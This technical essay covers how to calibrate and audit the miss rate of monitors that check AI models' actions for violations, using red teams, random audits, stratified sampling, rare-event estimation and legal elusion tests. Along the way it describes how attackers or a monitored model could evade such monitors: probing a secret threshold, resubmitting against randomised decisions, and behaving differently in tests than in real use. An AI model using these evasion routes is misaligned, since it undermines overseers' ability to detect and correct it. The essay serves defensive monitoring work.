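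An operator can test for this by fixing the threshold, then giving a new group of attackers whatever information a real attacker could obtain. Each attacker has the same time and number of attempts, counts as one trial, and succeeds if any attempt gets through. If 59 randomly chosen attackers all fail, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such attackers would succeed. One success among the 59 raises the limit to 7.8%. The 5% limit is a stronger claim than a 5% miss rate per attempt because it accounts for repeated attempts and learning.

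The claim still applies only to attackers with skill, information and time similar to the red team's. Real attackers are self-selected, and those with the most to gain may spend months on a task that the red team had a day for. They can also share methods, while the test assumes that they act independently. A company could reasonably use such a result to compare two monitors or decide whether to release one, but it would need to repeat the test as attack methods improve.

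### A model that behaves differently in tests

When the possible adversary is the monitored model itself, the operator usually collects calibration violations by testing it. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave differently in each. If it commits no violations in tests, the operator can see that there is nothing to calibrate on. Clumsy violations in tests are more dangerous, because the calibration set looks adequate but leads the operator to set the threshold too high. In the running example, if violations score one standard deviation higher on average in tests than in real use, a threshold that misses 5% of them in tests misses 26% in real use.

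More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. Ray compares this setting to AI control research, in which a trusted monitor checks a model the operator doesn't trust. To calibrate the threshold, an operator could ask the model to produce violations that the monitor will miss, and use those instead of the ones it commits on its own. The threshold will be cautious only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would in real use. Attacks written by people and other models make calibration less dependent on the model's cooperation, and random audits of live traffic avoid that dependence by sampling what the model actually does.

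### Secret, random and changing thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for an attacker to pick a violation that scores just below it. But each decision shows the attacker which side of the threshold a case fell on, so they can gradually narrow down where it is. Secrecy also doesn't help catch violations that score far below any threshold the operator could feasibly set. Ray's bound and the correction by Gendler and colleagues hold even if the attacker knows the threshold. That makes them a sounder basis for a guarantee than secrecy, because an operator can't measure how much an attacker has learned.

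Random decisions can make a monitor easier to evade through repeated attempts. Suppose a fixed monitor misses 5% of violations. Resubmitting a violation it caught doesn't help, because it makes the same decision each time. If the monitor instead decides randomly on each submission, giving every violation a 5% chance of getting through, its miss rate is the same, but a violation submitted ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once.

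In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) proved this in general and confirmed it with image classifiers. A classifier that added fresh noise to each image became less accurate as the attacker repeated the same input, while one that reused the same noise did not. They also built fixed-noise versions of three random defences and tested them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Two were about as robust as the originals. For the third, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating among three noise patterns matched the original.

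The noise method of Zargarbashi and colleagues is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. It draws new noise for every submission, so the operator doesn't need to keep a permanent secret, but its error limit applies to only one submission. An operator could draw noise once per account instead, so that repeating a violation doesn't give the attacker another chance.

A random threshold also causes more false alarms. If the monitor in the running example switches at random between thresholds that miss 2% and 8%, it still misses 5% on average, but raises about 30,000 false alarms a month instead of 20,000. The benefit is that each attempt becomes riskier for the attacker. An attacker who can lower a violation's score to 2.0 but no further would always get past a known threshold of 2.055, but the random threshold would catch them half the time. Randomizing is worthwhile if one detection has serious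 consequences, such as the withdrawal of a model, but helps little if the attacker can simply try again. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) adds that attackers can detect randomness by repeating a probe and then allow for it.

Changing the threshold from time to time makes attackers' old knowledge of it less useful, but a violation that scored very low last month will still score very low this month. Replacing or retraining the monitor does more to make attackers' knowledge outdated, because it can change which violations score low. The operator then has to recalibrate the threshold, preferably on attacks aimed at the new monitor, because attacks designed to evade the old one may be unusually easy to catch.

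Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee even if an adversary chooses the cases. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) developed another such method, with stronger guarantees, in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. Both methods need feedback on missed violations, which an attacker has no reason to report.

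## Checking the miss rate with a limited number of audits

An operator needs at least 59 labelled violations to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with high confidence. In the running example, one action in 1,000 is a violation, so finding 59 by labelling actions at random would take about 59,000 labels, or nearly 3,000 hours at three minutes each. Finding 1,000 violations would allow a much less cautious threshold, but it would take a million labels, equal to a month's traffic.

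Reviewers also confirm violations among the flagged actions, and finding each one takes only about 22 reviews. But these violations all scored at or above the current threshold, so a calibration set made up of them would make the monitor appear to miss nothing. Operators therefore often stage violations or have a language model write them, but then they have no proof that real violations will score the same way.

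Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, which uses language models to scan agents' transcripts for flaws such as leaked answers. Real flaws were so scarce that the team added synthetic ones while developing the scanners, but left these out of the final test. They calculated that they needed about 100 verified flaws to get a usable estimate of the share a scanner catches. That means reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain a flaw, or 100,000 at the running example's rate. To save labour, they sampled flagged and cleared transcripts separately and reweighted the results, but they still had trouble finding 100 verified flaws. They estimated that one scanner for tool failures caught 74% of them, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

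### Random audits of cleared traffic

Staged violations can set the threshold, and audits of real traffic can then check it. The audits have to include cases the monitor cleared, because those are where the missed violations are. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to label 35,618 job postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote postings, but it mislabeled fewer than 1% of the non-remote ones, so a check of only the flagged postings would have been reassuring.

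In a random audit, the operator selects some of the month's cleared actions at random and has experts label them. The guarantee comes from the random selection, so it holds even if attackers have adapted, the monitored model behaves differently in tests, or one violation has led to ten others. As long as the selection is random and the labels are right, the sample represents that month's cleared actions, but not the next month's.

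Suppose the operator audits $a$ of $N$ cleared actions and finds no violations, and reviewers have confirmed $C$ violations among the flagged ones. With confidence 1 − δ,

$$\text{violations missed} \le U = N\,(1-\delta^{1/a}), \qquad \text{miss rate} \le \frac{U}{U+C}.$$

At δ = 5%, U is roughly 3N/a. The table applies this to the running example, with 979,070 cleared actions and 950 confirmed violations. The last column uses the exact binomial bound for an audit that finds one violation.

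| Audits | Missed violations possible if none found | Miss rate limit if none found | Miss rate limit if one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,929 | 76% | 83% |
| 3,000 | 977 | 51% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 293 | 24% | 33% |
| 30,000 | 98 | 9% | 14% |
| 58,700 | 50 | 5% | 8% |

So even if 3,000 audits find no violations, the monitor could still be missing half of all violations. Certifying a miss rate of at most 5% takes about as many labels as finding 59 violations by random sampling would have taken, and a good monitor can still fail the check. If the monitor had missed only ten violations that month, 58,700 audits would have a 45% chance of finding at least one of them.

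How tightly an audit limits the number of missed violations depends on the share of cleared actions the operator audits. Auditing 6% and finding no violations limits the misses to about 50, whatever the volume. An operator with a tenth of the traffic could allow only five misses, and would have to audit about 39% of the cleared actions to rule out more, even after accounting for sampling without replacement.

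Spreading the audits over several months reduces the number needed each month. If 10,000 audits a month find no missed violations for six months, the operator can claim a miss rate of at most 4.9% over the half-year, but the rate in any single month could have been much higher.

### Auditors who overlook violations

In cleared traffic, only about one action in 20,000 is a violation, and people tend to miss things they almost never see. Epping and Caplin (2026) call this the prevalence effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In their field experiment, labellers missed fewer rare cases when their feedback contained a balanced mix of positives and negatives, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. An operator could similarly mix known violations into the audit queue, which would also show how many of them the auditors catch.

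If auditors recognise only 80% of violations, the limit on missed violations after a clean audit rises by a quarter. After 3,000 clean audits, the limit is 1,221 instead of 977, and certifying a 5% miss rate takes about 73,400 audits. Mohl and colleagues assumed the same 80% when they planned their human grading.

The auditors shouldn't see the monitor's score either, since knowing that the monitor cleared a case may make them lenient. Farahat found a possible effect of this kind when a reader judged which jobs were remote. The judgements tracked pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though the difference was not conclusive.

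Language models can label far more cases than people can, but their false positives swamp rare violations. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the relation

$$\theta_L = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta),$$

where θ is the true share of violations, $\theta_L$ the share the model reports, $r$ the share of violations it recognises and $f$ its false positive rate. If θ and $f$ are both 0.1%, about half of the reported violations are false. Among the running example's cleared actions, the same $f$ would produce about 20 false reports for every real violation. Solving the equation for θ corrects the estimate, but only if the operator knows $f$ to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. It is safer to have people check every violation that the model reports.

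### Sampling suspicious cases more often

A simple random audit spends most of its labels on actions that are almost certainly harmless. In the running example, 93% of the missed violations score between 1 and 2.055, where only 14% of the cleared actions lie. An operator can divide the cleared actions into score ranges, or strata, and sample each at its own rate. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ actions and $a_h$ audits there find $m_h$ violations, the estimated number of missed violations is

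$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{a_h}.$$

The estimate is right on average however badly the score ranks cases, because each stratum is weighted by its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models' confidence in their own answers, which can be badly miscalibrated and still useful for forming strata. The variance is smallest under Neyman allocation, which makes $a_h$ proportional to $N_h$ times the standard deviation of the labels in the stratum. The table shows this allocation for 10,000 audits, assuming the operator knows the score distributions.

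| Score | Cleared actions | Violations among them | Audits | Actions each audit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.055 | 139,000 | 46.5 | 6,610 | 21 |
| 0 to 1 | 341,000 | 3.4 | 2,790 | 122 |
| Below 0 | 500,000 | 0.1 | 600 | 830 |

The standard error falls from 70 missed violations to 38. A simple random sample would need about 33,000 audits to do as well.

Score-based sampling weakens the guarantee, though. If all 10,000 audits are clean, the stratum below zero, which gets 600 of them, could still contain nearly 2,500 violations. Under simple random sampling, the limit for all traffic is 293. Without an assumption about where violations lie, auditing every stratum at the same rate gives the best guarantee. Even if we assume that violations never become more common as the score falls, the limit only comes back down to 293. Score-based sampling therefore helps estimate the miss rate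 and find misses to learn from, but it doesn't reduce the number of audits needed to prove a limit.

Choi and colleagues also show how much a poor allocation can increase the error of an estimate. They estimated a model's accuracy, about 81%, from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they divided the labels equally among the confidence strata, 2.46 when they divided them in proportion to stratum size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation.

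Instead of using strata, an operator can give each case its own probability of selection. Dobi and colleagues do this at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, where they measure the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. A post with $C_j$ views and a risk score of $s_j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = C_j\,(s_j^{\,c}+\epsilon),$$

and its chance of selection on each draw, $p_j$, is proportional to this weight. The small constant ε ensures that even posts with very low scores can be drawn. For a monitor, every action counts once, so $C_j$ is 1. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th audited action is a violation and 0 otherwise, the number of missed violations is estimated by

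$$\hat M = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{i=1}^{a}\frac{Y_i}{p_i}.$$

The system has run daily for over a year, with a language model as labeller and people checking part of its work. Taking the risk score into account raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. In a simulation, raising the exponent $c$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. Relying on the score too heavily widened the interval, which was 2.9 times as wide with $c$ = 4 as with $c$ = 1.

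The interval widens because a few low-score violations carry large weights. In the table above, a violation scored between 1 and 2.055 adds 21 to the estimate, and one scored below 0 adds 830. Finding one violation below 0 would move the estimated miss rate from around 5% to nearly 50%. In most months the audit finds none there, and the usual formula then estimates that stratum's variance as zero, which makes the interval misleadingly narrow even though the operator has little information about violations there. Farahat had a milder version of this problem, in which one reading could stand for 300 postings.

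The surprising case should not be discarded as an outlier, because the estimate is right on average only if such cases count in full. Dobi and colleagues relabel the same sample and send the most influential positives to experts before they accept a jump as real. If the label stands, the operator can draw more audits from the case's stratum, which lowers the weight of each.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

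Prediction-powered inference uses machine labels for the bulk of the data and human labels to correct them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator. Let $g_j$ be the machine's label for case $j$ and $Z_j$ the human one. With $L$ cases that people have labelled and $U$ others that only the machine has,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=L+1}^{L+U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\,(Z_j-\lambda g_j).$$

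The first term is the machine's estimate, scaled by λ, and the second measures how far it is off. Bias in the machine's labels cancels out for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and a well-chosen λ can't do worse than that.

How much the machine labels help depends on how many false positives they contain. Suppose a second model labels all the cleared actions in the running example and correctly flags 40 of the 50 violations. If it also flags ten harmless actions, the best λ is 0.8, and the operator needs only 36% as many human labels for the same precision. If it flags 400 harmless actions, a false positive rate of only 0.04%, the operator needs 93% as many. Setting λ to 1 in that case would make the estimate about eight times as variable as using no machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of human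 labels, which reduce to the classical ones when the predictions carry no information.

Choi and colleagues tested a related method, which corrects a judge's verdicts for its measured error rates. They paired eight models as judges and test-takers on a collection of difficult questions. Under idealised conditions, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairs, and in none on a second collection that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

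When violations are this rare, the machine's reports are more useful as a list of cases to check. In the example with 400 false reports, people could read all 440 reported actions and find the 40 violations. They would still have to audit a random sample of the remaining cleared actions to bound how many violations both models missed.

### Stopping when the answer is clear enough

Auditors want to check results as they come in and stop once the estimate is precise enough, and anytime-valid methods allow this. These methods take the kind of betting game that can test whether the miss rate has risen and use it to build an interval for the rate itself.

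Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, decide case by case whether to ask a person. They audit case $t$ with a known probability $\pi_t$, which is higher when they are less sure what a person would say and never falls below a fixed minimum. If $\hat m_t$ is the human label predicted from the machine's output, and $R_t$ is 1 for an audited case and 0 otherwise, a case contributes, in the simplest version,

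$$\hat m_t + \frac{R_t}{\pi_t}\,(Y_t-\hat m_t).$$

These contributions average out to the true rate even if the predictions are poor. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the full method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, audit a fixed dataset in a similar way, choosing strata by their size and uncertainty. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, they estimated the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points after a median of 603 audits, compared with 4,021 for an earlier anytime-valid method. They also extend the method to estimate the share of one species' records that are labeled correctly, which corresponds to one minus the miss rate.

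Neither paper deals with anything as rare as a missed violation. A margin of two percentage points is nearly 400 times the share of violations in the running example's cleared traffic. Low audit probabilities also slow the betting. If the operator audits some cases with a probability of 1%, a single miss among them counts as 100 misses, and the bets must be small enough that no such result can wipe out the money. For a monitor, these methods mainly help by letting the operator stop early when the miss rate is very high.

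### Estimating rare failures by sampling the model

Some researchers avoid waiting for rare failures by making them common on purpose. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, wanted to know how often a model would answer a given harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 such requests when they took its single most likely reply, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries. To estimate such small probabilities, they altered the model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sampled $k$ replies from it, and reweighted them:

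$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to reply $x_i$, and $h$ is 1 if the reply is harmful. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe version. While the replies are being generated, it shifts the sampling budget to the partial replies that look most informative.

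*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate the rates of failures that safety training has made rare, such as comparing secret codes in a way that leaks information through timing. The method reverses the change that training made to the model's word probabilities, and keeps going until the failure is common. It then uses the failures at that point to estimate how fast the rate changes, and extrapolates back to the original rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 using around 1,000 labelled outputs, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands.

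An operator could adapt the reweighted estimator to measure a monitor's miss rate by counting only the harmful replies that the monitor clears, then dividing by the estimate for all harmful replies. The violations would come from the monitored model itself, with known weights. But this method needs access to the model's probabilities and covers only the prompts tested. Reichherzer and colleagues also found that reweighting can be very inaccurate when a failure takes several forms and the altered model doesn't reproduce them all. A threefold error is harmless for some purposes, but it would mean that a miss rate estimated at 5% could be anywhere between 1.7% and 15%.

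### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have faced the same problem for years. In a lawsuit, a party may have to hand over every relevant document among millions, and software ranks the documents so that people read only those likely to be relevant. In an elusion test, people check a random sample of the unread documents and count the relevant ones. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about neck-worn fans in which a court order required the plaintiff to run this test.

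The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. It corresponds to a monitor's selective risk and has the same weakness. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that the field had an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the running example, 2% of the cleared actions is about 19,600, nearly 20 times the total number of violations. Even if 2,399 audits found no violations, they would only give an upper bound of 56% on the miss rate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors of implying that a sample's margin of error also applies to recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

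The test works better in court than it would for most monitors because relevant documents are common. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, reviewers sample 1,078 documents from a discard pile of about 100,000 and find three that are relevant. That suggests the pile contains 60 to 810 relevant documents. Reviewers had already found about 4,000, so recall is between 83% and 99%.

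ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling the discard pile alone can still overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have read and classified. For a monitor, this means auditing the flagged actions that reviewers dismissed, which takes little work because there are few of them. In the running example, if 3,000 audits from the roughly 20,000 dismissed actions found no violations, the upper bound on wrongly dismissed violations would be about 20.

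*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) criticises the habit of repeating the test until it passes. Under this practice, reviewers who find a relevant document in the sample add it to the training data, continue the review and test again. A monitor just outside its limit has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. An operator who expects to retry can divide δ in advance, for example into 2.5% for the first test and 1.25% for the second. Certifying a 5% miss rate would then take about 72,200 clean audits at the first test and 85,800 at the second.

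Their own rule avoids the problem by drawing a random sample of relevant documents before the review starts. Reviewers then work down the ranking until they have found a set number of the sampled documents. This rule is the umbrella algorithm with review order in place of the score, and it uses the same binomial formula. Lewis and colleagues also found that using the smallest valid sample usually increased the total work, because reviewers had to read much further down the ranking. For one topic, the most work needed in any of 100 simulated reviews was 14 times greater with 14 sample documents than with 30.

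### Dividing the budget

Increasing the number of calibration violations from 100 to 1,000 cuts the running example's false alarms from about 58,000 to 27,000 a month. The 900 extra violations pay for themselves within a month if each costs less than about 34 reviews do. Beyond that, even perfect knowledge of the score distribution would save only another 7,000 reviews a month, so money is better spent elsewhere, such as on making staged violations more realistic.

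Suppose the operator can then pay for 30,000 labels a month and uses the threshold of 2.055. Reviewing the 20,930 flagged actions leaves 9,070 labels. Reviewers will find about 14 more violations a month if they use these labels on the actions just below the threshold, but only about one every two months if they use them on random audits. Reviewing more suspicious cases is therefore the better way to stop violations, as long as violations score the way the operator thinks they do. Random audits test that belief. They can reveal attacks that score far below the threshold, and if all 9,070 audited actions are clean, they bound the miss rate at 25% without any assumption about how violations score.

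An operator in this position can claim that the miss rate is at most 5% if real violations resemble the calibration set, and that it was at most 25% last month whether or not they do. The second bound can get close to the first only after many months of audits that find no missed violations. I would therefore reserve a fixed share of each month's budget for random audits, sampling all scores at the same rate, before adding extra audits of suspicious cases.

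### When an audit finds a miss

One missed violation in an audit is weak evidence that the threshold is too high. A monitor that misses exactly 5% of violations, the most the limit allows, lets 50 through each month. In that case, 10,000 random audits have a 40% chance of finding at least one missed violation, a 9% chance of finding two or more, and a 1.5% chance of finding three or more. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is above the limit needs to find at least three.

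The score of the missed violation can be more informative than the number of misses. A miss at 1.9 is expected from the calibration. A miss at 0 or below is much less likely, because the running example produces such a violation only about once every nine months, and 10,000 audits have about a one in 900 chance of catching one in a given month. It is probably a kind of violation that the calibration set lacks. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would flag half of all traffic, so the operator should instead search the logs for similar cases and retrain the monitor on them.

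For ordinary misses, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, provide a rule that adjusts the threshold automatically. Reviewers check every flagged case and a random share γ of the cleared ones. With scores between 0 and 1 and a step size η, the threshold changes as follows:

- When reviewers confirm a flagged violation, it rises by ηα.
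- When a spot check finds a missed violation, it falls by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

The second step is much larger because each miss found stands for many that nobody saw. With α = 5% and γ = 1%, one miss outweighs 1,880 catches. Whatever the violations look like, the expected number that escape review, divided by the expected number of violations $n$, differs from α by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta+1/\gamma}{n}.$$

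This improves on the similar algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues, whose margin shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, although their guarantee holds with high confidence and this one holds on average. In tests on replies to harmful requests, the rule kept the share of unsafe replies that escaped review close to its target, but 21–30% of all the replies tested were unsafe.

When violations are rare, the operator has to choose between a threshold that moves sharply after each discovered miss and a guarantee that takes a long time to tighten. If one discovered miss should lower the threshold by no more than 0.1, η must be about 0.001. The margin is then 1,040/n, which is still nearly nine percentage points after a year and 12,000 violations. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a version for rare errors that limits missed violations as a share of all cases. However, a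 monitor that flags nothing can meet that limit.
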